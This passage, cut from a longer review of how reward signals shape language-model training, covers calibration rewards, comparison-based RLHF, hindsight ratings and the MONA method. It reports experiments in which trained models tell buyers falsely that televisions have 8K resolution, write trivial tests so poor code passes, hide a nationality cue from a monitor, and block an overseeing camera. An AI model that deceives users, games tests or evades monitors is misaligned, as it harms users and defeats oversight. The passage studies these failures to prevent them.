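| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the gap between the two trained models may come from practice, since the model rewarded only for correctness never had to state a confidence during training. But the base model had no such practice either, and on the other questions it was better calibrated than the model rewarded only for correctness. The correctness reward itself therefore seems to have harmed calibration somewhat.

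The two rewards used the same labels. The rater still only marks answers right or wrong, because the model supplies the extra number. The overconfidence is therefore a fault in the signal, and the developer can reduce it without asking more of the rater.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the reward used by Damani and colleagues and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

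If abstaining is rewarded, someone still has to choose t, which means deciding how bad a mistake is. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when a mistake would do little harm and abstain when it would do a lot. The four models in their experiment did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering.

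### From rankings to Borda count

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. It is consistent with every confidence threshold t between 0 and 1, so it does not determine whether a model that is 40% sure should answer. Comparisons between answers have the same limitation. They are still a central tool for training language models because they are easier to collect than precise scores, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes.

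The way RLHF uses comparisons is similar to an election rule called Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the options. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. The option with the most points wins. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters.

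If every pair of options appears equally often in the data, a reward model fitted to comparisons also ranks the options by number of wins. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an option with more wins gets a higher score. A policy trained to maximise the score therefore chooses the Borda winner. If some pairs appear more often than others, the highest-scoring option can change. Zhao and colleagues credit the equivalence between standard RLHF and Borda count to a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

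Zhao and colleagues apply the equivalence to an unusual election, in which the voters are the questions that users ask and the candidates are the strategies a model could use to answer them. In their example, the model cannot tell three questions apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. Suppose three users ask the health assistant about ibuprofen in similar words, and the third has a kidney condition that the assistant fails to recognise as important. The figures below are illustrative, but they satisfy the conditions of their example and give the same Borda totals.

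| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total worth | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Careful answer with warnings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Referral to a doctor, no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

The careful answer has the highest total worth across the three questions, but it loses narrowly to the brief answer on the first two and to the referral on the third. The rankings do not record how narrow these losses are, or that the brief answer fails completely on the third question. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives the brief answer a score about 0.47 above the careful one, and the policy learns to be brief. Every comparison was correct, so this is a signal fault. Scores from the same rater would have favoured the careful answer.

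The problem arises only if the model can't tell the questions apart. If it could recognise the third user's situation, it would do best to answer the first two briefly and refer the third, for a total of 3. The comparisons would be enough to teach it to do this.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when models learn to reason. A model that backtracks, stopping to recheck or revise its work, makes fewer uncorrected mistakes but writes longer answers. They examined responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found that most of its backtracking served no purpose, since a model cannot easily predict when a check will be useful. Like the careful answer, backtracking may therefore be slightly worse on most problems and much better on a few.

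To test how raters would treat backtracking, the researchers found two correct solutions to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for the human rater, preferred the direct solution in a substantial majority of cases. Because both solutions were correct, the test left out problems where backtracking would have rescued a wrong answer. The result shows that a rater can reasonably prefer the direct solution case by case, but it does not measure how much performance a policy trained on those preferences would lose. Telling raters to reward backtracking would help, but the developer must already know that backtracking is useful.

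### How large the loss from comparisons can be

Another training method might do better on the three-strategy example, but Zhao and colleagues' theorem about perfect comparisons covers every algorithm that learns from them. For a pretrained model with m strategies, there is always an objective on which the best attainable policy outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This holds even if the algorithm can request comparisons during training.

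In the proof, the algorithm receives no information about the strength of preferences. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the questions fall into ten equally large groups that the model cannot tell apart. Each group has a different favourite strategy, and the rater reports all the rankings correctly. Whatever policy the algorithm chooses, it must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose the choice of strategy matters much only for the group with this neglected favourite. For these questions, the favourite is worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost 0. For all other questions, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

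The trained policy then earns about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.019 per question. A policy that always used the neglected strategy would earn about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, more than five times as much. The algorithm could not have learned this from the rankings, because they would have been identical if a different group had been the one that cared.

The theorem treats post-training as a choice among existing strategies. It also assumes that the possible questions greatly outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal categories of question, so the model cannot find the ideal strategy for each one. That is realistic for a general assistant, but less so for a narrow task. Most importantly, the proof uses the worst objective for each algorithm. In real use, the model may well already behave sensibly on the questions with the highest stakes, and the loss would then be much smaller.

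The theorem also assumes that raters never err. If real raters err as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, they choose the better option 62% of the time when the gap in worth is 0.5 and barely more than 50% of the time when it is 0.01, so enough repeated comparisons would recover the gaps.

But if raters respond to the ratio of the two values, they would choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.5 as often as an answer worth 0.02 over one worth 0.01, about two-thirds of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this second pattern the possible loss grows in proportion to m itself. Developers cannot easily check which pattern their raters follow.

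A small amount of cardinal information is enough to remove most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result from voting theory for a method that combines rankings with a few questions about how much the options are worth. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of m, and the loss stays within a constant factor however many strategies there are. The extra ratings could be amounts or flags on especially bad answers.

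### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. The health assistant could have two versions. Version A corrects a dangerous answer on one prompt, and version B improves the wording on another. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but the first cares more about the danger and the second about the wording. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same version for both, and one of them gets the version they like less. Therefore, no algorithm can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone. The proof doesn't depend on raters disagreeing, since it treats each developer's preferences separately and each set is consistent.

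This matters only if training has to trade performance on one prompt for performance on another. If a single policy could give the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. To see whether trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the recorded preferences, fell, but for 27% of prompts the loss ended higher than it started. This result comes from one training run, and a higher loss does not always mean a worse answer. Still, the result suggests that the model improved on some prompts at the expense of others, without any information about which ones mattered more.

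Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. An improvement worth $5 should be worth as much as five $1 improvements, a property that an ordinary five-point scale lacks. They prove that, with enough data, training on these amounts finds the most preferred model. The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

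People are bad at giving consistent scores. One rater may give a number ten times as high as another's for the same improvement, and the same rater may be stricter in the afternoon than in the morning. Researchers have long preferred comparisons for this reason.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that their raters still compare two answers, and only add an amount on a scale they use every day. The researchers divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to correct for generous and strict raters. The 25,000 judgements they collected also look sensible. One of the largest amounts was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a list of data structures, and one of the smallest was for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" when both answers were accurate. The researchers cite the 55.92% lower error in predicting held-out amounts as evidence that the amounts contain more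 signal than noise.

That test favours the model trained on amounts, but another of their experiments avoids this problem. Raters saw two models that differed on only three prompts, gave a comparison and an amount for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on the comparisons did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts led to an acceptable choice 91.67% of the time, compared with 33.33% for the comparisons.

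To remove human error, Whitfill and Slocum also used a reward model as a simulated perfect rater. They trained one policy on the size of the score gap between two answers and another only on which answer scored higher. The policy trained on gap sizes achieved a 50% higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. However, the first policy's training formula was based on squared error and the second's was the usual DPO formula, so the lost information may not explain the whole difference.

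The gains were smaller with real ratings and ordinary training. The results below show how often each trained model produced the response raters had preferred.

| Test on held-out prompts | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Prompts weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Prompts where the answers differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
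| Prompts where they differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on amounts hardly changed the number of prompts on which the model gave the better response, but it shifted those successes from style to substance. This is what one would expect if the amounts determined what was given up in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with those of GPT-4, the share of wins rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative improvement from a very low base.

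### When finer ratings add error

A comparison doesn't record the size of a preference, so it also leaves out any mistake the rater makes about that size. Suppose training must choose between one improvement worth 1 and two others worth 0.6 each. Counting wins favors the pair, which is the right choice because the pair is worth 1.2 in total. If training instead used the rater's estimates of size, and the rater overstated the single improvement by 30%, it would appear to be worth 1.3 and training would choose wrongly. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and two minor improvements are worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favors the minor improvements, which is the wrong choice. Using the estimates would lead to the same mistake only if the rater understated the medical correction by a factor of more than 250.

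Amounts are therefore most useful when the stakes differ widely between prompts. Even rough amounts are likely to help with an assistant that handles both spelling and drug doses. Amounts are riskiest when the stakes are similar and the raters are careless, and they might add more noise than information for a tool that only rewrites sentences.

The errors that finer ratings introduce mostly depend on both the rater and the scale. A perfect rater would not overstate an improvement, and an imperfect rater could not overstate it in a plain comparison. If the rater prefers the wrong answer, switching to a comparison does not help, and asking for an amount can make the damage worse. A user who loves flattery may offer a large amount for a flattering reply, and training would then give that one mistaken preference more weight than several correct ones.

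Flags on especially bad answers are a compromise between the two kinds of rating. The rater makes one additional judgement, whether an answer is unacceptable, but doesn't have to say exactly how bad it is. In the ibuprofen example, a flag on the brief answer to the third question would show that it had failed badly, which the rankings concealed. The developer would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a flag, just as with the penalty for a wrong answer.

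## Rating before or after the consequences are known

Suppose a user asks the health assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with "my tablets" but doesn't name them. A rater could judge the response at several points in time, and would know something different at each.

| When the rater judges | What the rater knows | What the rater has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing a proposal | The proposed reply or action | How the user will react, and everything after that |
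| At the end of the reply | The finished reply and the impression it made | Whether the advice is right and what it will lead to |
| After a further exchange | The user's answer and the assistant's next reply | What the advice will lead to |
| After living with the result | What happened to the user | What other advice would have led to |

For a plain text reply the first two moments almost coincide. They differ when the assistant can act, for instance by ordering the medicine.

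In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a reply when it ends. Waiting longer gives them more evidence, but it delays training, and sound advice can still turn out badly through bad luck. Developers also can't let people take dangerous combinations of medicines just to collect better ratings. Several research groups have therefore simulated the consequences.

### A shopping adviser that pleases buyers and misleads them

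In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models as shopping advisers. In each scenario, the adviser saw a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products, such as televisions. The table could leave a feature unspecified. The buyer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could learn about the features only by asking the adviser. The buyer then chose one product or none.

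The researchers calculated the buyer's true utility from the choice. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the buyer and then chose the better of two consultations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In the immediate version, the simulated buyer judged the consultations without learning how the purchase turned out. In the hindsight version, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

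The table shows the results for advisers based on Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a reward model.

| Algorithm | When the simulated buyer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
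| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, and it scores −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of consultations ended in an unsuitable purchase. The buyers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The adviser trained with hindsight correctly replied that none of the options had it.

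Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with advisers on restaurants and online courses. Training also affected performance outside the training task. On a set of hallucination tests, a Llama-3-8B model averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after training on immediate shopping ratings and 50% after training on hindsight ratings.

### Why hindsight removes the reward for false hopes

The researchers' explanation is that an immediate rating contains a forecast, and the adviser can influence that forecast. Let s be the true state of affairs (whether the television has 8K resolution), d the buyer's decision and U(s, d) the resulting utility. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

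immediate: E[U(s, d)], with s drawn from the buyer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight: E[U(s, d)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

Suppose buying a television has a utility of 1 for the buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The television lacks 8K, but the adviser claims that it has it, and the buyer, now 90% confident, buys it. The buyer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest reply would have led to no purchase and a utility of 0, so immediate ratings favour the false claim. Ratings given after the buyer learns the truth favour the honest reply, because the purchase turned out to have a utility of −1.

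A simulated outcome can have the same effect even if the simulation is imperfect. The world model does not receive the conversation, so the adviser cannot make its predictions more optimistic and has no incentive to try. But the predictions still have to be roughly right. If the world model wrongly gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K resolution, the purchase would be worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and training would still favor honesty. If it gave an 80% chance, the purchase would appear worth 0.6 and training would reward the false claim. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the adviser's own smaller model, PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

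They also prove a bound on what a rater misses by looking only N steps ahead. With a discount factor γ, the unseen later consequences can change the difference between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50, so a short simulation may not be enough when harm comes late. The proof assumes that raters respond to the consequences as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

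### What people thought before and after learning the outcome

The ratings used in training came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues tested two trained advisers with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked an adviser about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

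| Result | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers received nearly the same first ratings, although one was much worse. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. Because the same people gave both ratings, a difference between groups of raters can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65.

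This makes the inflated expectations a joint fault of the buyers' limited foresight and the timing of the question. Buyers who could foresee the result would have marked the false claims down at once, and ordinary buyers did mark them down when the researchers asked later. This classification assumes that buyers are asked how good the advice was. If the developer asks only how satisfied they feel at that moment, a high rating is accurate, and the fault lies wholly in the choice of question.

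The shopping task suits hindsight unusually well because a single fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read replies the researchers generated in advance. The consequences of medical or career advice are harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate methods.

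### Clarifying questions look worse before the next turn

Sometimes the rater needs to see only one more exchange to judge a reply. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about taking ibuprofen with "my tablets" take blood pressure tablets, and 40% take blood thinners. An assistant that assumes they mean blood pressure tablets gives 60% of them the answer they need right away. An assistant that asks which tablets they take can help all of them, but only in its next reply. A rater who sees only the first reply has to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question.

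Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the language models of the time rarely asked for clarification because raters who judge a single turn may favour complete but presumptuous answers. They did not measure this bias, but they tested labels collected after the next turn.

They used factual questions that several annotators had answered, and treated each distinct answer as the one a simulated user expected. One model asked a clarifying question, another replied as each user would, and each user then got a final answer based on that exchange. A clarifying question ranked higher if more users got the answer they expected. As a baseline, the researchers had an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, rank the same candidate questions.

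The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of expected answers that it finds.

| Base model | Trained on examples only | Then trained on single-turn rankings | Then trained on next-turn rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Next-turn rankings beat single-turn rankings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. All the systems compared always asked a question, so the result shows that later labels select better questions but doesn't show that raters wrongly prefer direct answers. The rankings also differed in more than timing, because the next-turn labels used the expected answers, which the final test also used, while the existing reward model had no access to them.

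Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare whole conversations. They point out that a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a good bargaining strategy. In their simulated teacher-student lessons, training on whole-conversation comparisons worked better than training on single turns.

### Rewards from simulated conversations

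Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, isolate the effect of timing better. They give each reply a reward equal to the expected score of the conversation it leads to:

reward of a reply = E[score of the whole conversation, given everything up to and including the reply]

To estimate a reply's consequences, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to w further turns. The score combines task success with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. If w = 0, the same measures apply immediately after the reply.

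On a document-writing task, looking one to three turns ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than not looking ahead (w = 0). The score had the same components in both cases, so the improvement came from when the researchers applied them. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the method increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%.

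Rating after simulated consequences helps only if the simulated future resembles a real one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a person, and another was trained on real users' messages. The same language-model judges scored every completed conversation.

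The researchers then had 283 people compare the trained assistants with the original one. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons, which is no real improvement, although its training reward had risen. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58.1%. The role-playing model tended to be too cooperative and to write overly orderly messages, so the assistant got little practice with confused or impatient people. On a separate benchmark, using a larger model of real users improved results, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

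Methods from October 2026 combine early and late judgements. *MIMESIS* (2026) bases the main reward on complete conversations and also turns the simulated user's reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training on the average rating across all turns. In one version, a judge rates each reply using only the conversation up to that point. A clarifying question can then earn credit through better ratings on later turns, but the judge still rates the question itself before seeing what it leads to.

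A rating after the next turn can also encourage too many questions if it ignores the user's time. Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore prefer a direct answer when it ties with a clarifying question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations, giving credit when the assistant identifies what the user means and subtracting points for the amount of text it writes and for unhelpful questions. K2-Think V2 identified the meaning 74% of the time, with about four clarifying turns on average, but scored −4.24, mainly because its output was long. GPT-4.1 identified the meaning 79% of the time with about 1.2 turns and scored 0.66.

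Undervaluing a useful question is a joint fault, like the shopping adviser's false promises. A rater who could foresee the rest of the conversation would see the question's value immediately, and an ordinary rater may see it one turn later.

### When the interaction changes the rater's preferences

The shopping study assumes that the buyer wants the same thing before and after the purchase. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what happens when this is false. In one of their examples, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100 per step, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, who rates it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps of conspiracy content receive these totals:

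| Whose judgement counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Later judgement helped the shopper, but here it gives the system the strongest incentive to change Bob. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the last row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

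Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it can fail in other cases. If Bob already believed, the system would keep him believing, even if he might later have changed his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and all of them have serious flaws. Some encourage harmful influence, and others are too cautious to be useful. One rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as no help from the system. In Bob's case, this rule permits only doing nothing. The examples are small and invented, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

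Unlike the buyer, Bob makes no factual error in any of the ratings above. Each rating accurately reflects what he prefers at the time, so a more accurate rater would not settle which rating to use. The developer has to make a moral judgement about which changes of mind are legitimate before choosing when to collect the rating.

### Scoring the choice or the result in Newcomb's problem

The timing of a rating can affect an agent's decision even when the overseer makes no mistakes and has stable preferences. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

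Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 million, or $900,000, and taking both has one of 0.1 × $1 million + $1,000, or $101,000, so this theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

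Suppose an overseer rewards the agent according to how much money the agent makes. The agent uses one of these theories to maximise its reward, and the overseer may use the other to estimate what a choice is worth.

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Causal | Either | Both boxes |
| The money | Evidential | Either | One box |
| Only the choice | Either | Causal | Both boxes |
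| Only the choice | Either | Evidential | One box |

In Newcomb's problem, an overseer that sees how much money the agent received gives that amount as the reward. The overseer's decision theory then has no effect, and the agent uses its own theory to work out how to get more. An overseer that sees only the agent's choice has to estimate the money. If it uses evidential decision theory, it would give a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice directly causes this reward, so even an agent that uses causal decision theory takes one box.

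Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer assign the reward before observing anything new about the world. Rating this early makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. But ratings based on results can also reward strategies that the overseer does not understand.

If an evidential overseer watches a causal agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and accurately reports the money, the agent still follows a decision theory that the overseer rejects. By the overseer's standards, the fault is in the signal, because every reward is accurate and scoring the choice before the outcome is known would change what the agent chooses.

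The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of its situation and maximises its reward exactly. Oesterheld also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. The proof does not show which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues investigate that question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for algorithms that learn to estimate the value of actions.

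## How far ahead training looks, and whether approval depends on outcomes

A rater may judge a step before anyone knows its consequences, but training with a long horizon still credits that step with later rewards. A step the rater disliked can then become more common because it makes a later reward easier to earn.

Suppose the health assistant first writes a checklist of what good advice on ibuprofen must cover, and then writes the advice. A rater marks the advice against the checklist. Flattering the rater to get a high mark is single-step reward hacking, because one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Writing a short, easy checklist and then careless advice that satisfies it is multi-step reward hacking, which is Farquhar and colleagues' term for cases where the high total reward depends on at least two steps together, none of which would have been enough alone.

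"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" argues that multi-step hacking is harder to detect than single-step hacking, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones and a long series of steps can lead to situations no overseer has seen before. MONA aims to remove the incentive for such exploits even when nobody can detect them.

### What the two methods maximise

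At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

MONA drops the later rewards and adds a forecast. In simplified notation, it maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight.

The figures below are illustrative. Both checklists are correct and earn the same immediate reward, but the overseer expects the thorough one to be more useful. Both methods use the same rewards, including the approval, and ordinary training uses γ = 1.

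| First step | Immediate reward | Approval | Later reward for the advice | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy checklist | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours the easy checklist, MONA favours the thorough one. MONA still rewards the advice at the second step, so the assistant learns to write advice that meets the thorough checklist. The overseer only had to find the easy checklist slightly less useful, not recognise it as the start of an exploit. If the overseer had rated the two equally, MONA would have favoured neither, and if the overseer had preferred the easy one, MONA would have reinforced it.

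Farquhar and colleagues put this into practice by letting the system complete whole tasks, splitting the record into single steps, and running a standard training algorithm on those steps.

They also prove a result about incentives using a causal diagram. In the diagram, an agent has an incentive to control anything through which its action can affect a reward. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer, so MONA does nothing to prevent flattery or other single-step exploits.

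### Three experiments with the same rewards

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. They gave both the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding experiment described earlier, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote its own tests and then the code. The rating of its tests covered only their correctness and counted a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the code's real quality with separate tests.

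With ordinary training, the model earned more reward but wrote worse code. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Each copy of the test was correct, so the repetition did not hurt the rating. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on the separate tests, and its code did sort the list. Models trained with MONA also tried easy tests during training, so they could have learned the exploit.

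In the loan experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application, then saw only that summary when deciding whether to accept or reject the applicant. A second language model monitored the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

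Across five seeds, the model trained the ordinary way scored well above 0.4, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to put an indirect cue about nationality into its summaries and to use it in its decisions. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

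In one version of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and used the indirect cue, probably because it already tended to avoid such remarks before this training. The penalty therefore can't fully explain the concealment.

The researchers also checked whether the exploit needed two steps. Early in ordinary training, an unmodified copy of Gemini could use the summaries about as well as the trained model could, so most of the exploit was in the first step. Later the trained model was clearly better at using them, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

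The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. On a simulated 4×4 grid, an agent earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes. For example, an intended solution that takes 6 moves would earn 0.94, while an exploit that takes 20 would earn 1.80.

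An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera. An agent trained with MONA, using approval calculated from a policy that does the task as intended, learned to push in one box. In a further test, an agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so after MONA training, so MONA can remove an exploit as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

None of these exploits is a rater fault, because the same ratings led to hacking under one method and not under the other. In the coding and grid experiments, the rewards were largely accurate but measured something too narrow, so the exploits were signal faults. The loan exploit was a joint fault, because a perfect monitor would have noticed the cue, and its penalty of up to 1 would have outweighed the gain from using nationality.

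The researchers designed these settings to contain an exploit that ordinary training could find, so the results don't show how common such exploits are. In a fourth setting, an auction game, they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

Assigning credit to each step more precisely is no substitute for a shorter horizon. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 14 billion parameters in simulated grids. Reinforcement learning raised the visible reward but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes made it worse. More precise credit assignment did not change this. If the reward is flawed, more precise credit assignment may only help training find the actions that exploit it.

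### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A developer can also choose a horizon of several steps, add up the rewards within it, and add the overseer's forecast at the end. Rewards beyond the horizon count for nothing, whereas a discount factor only shrinks them. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 0.5% of its value.

In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent more likely to complete the task but also more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor forecaster. The agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

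The safe horizon depended on how difficult the exploit was. When the researchers changed the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A developer outside the laboratory won't know how many steps the easiest exploit takes, so this result doesn't give them a specific horizon to use.

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward either. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent happens to choose the path that is best in the long run, while the second pursues a reward that comes before a large loss. Only an agent that optimises perfectly over the whole task is certain to do at least as well as the others.

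### Six ways to construct approval

A short horizon prevents multi-step hacking only if the approval doesn't reintroduce later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to build approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the action would help | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
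| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the system continues, without seeing what it does next | Plans that the overseer understands but might not have thought of |
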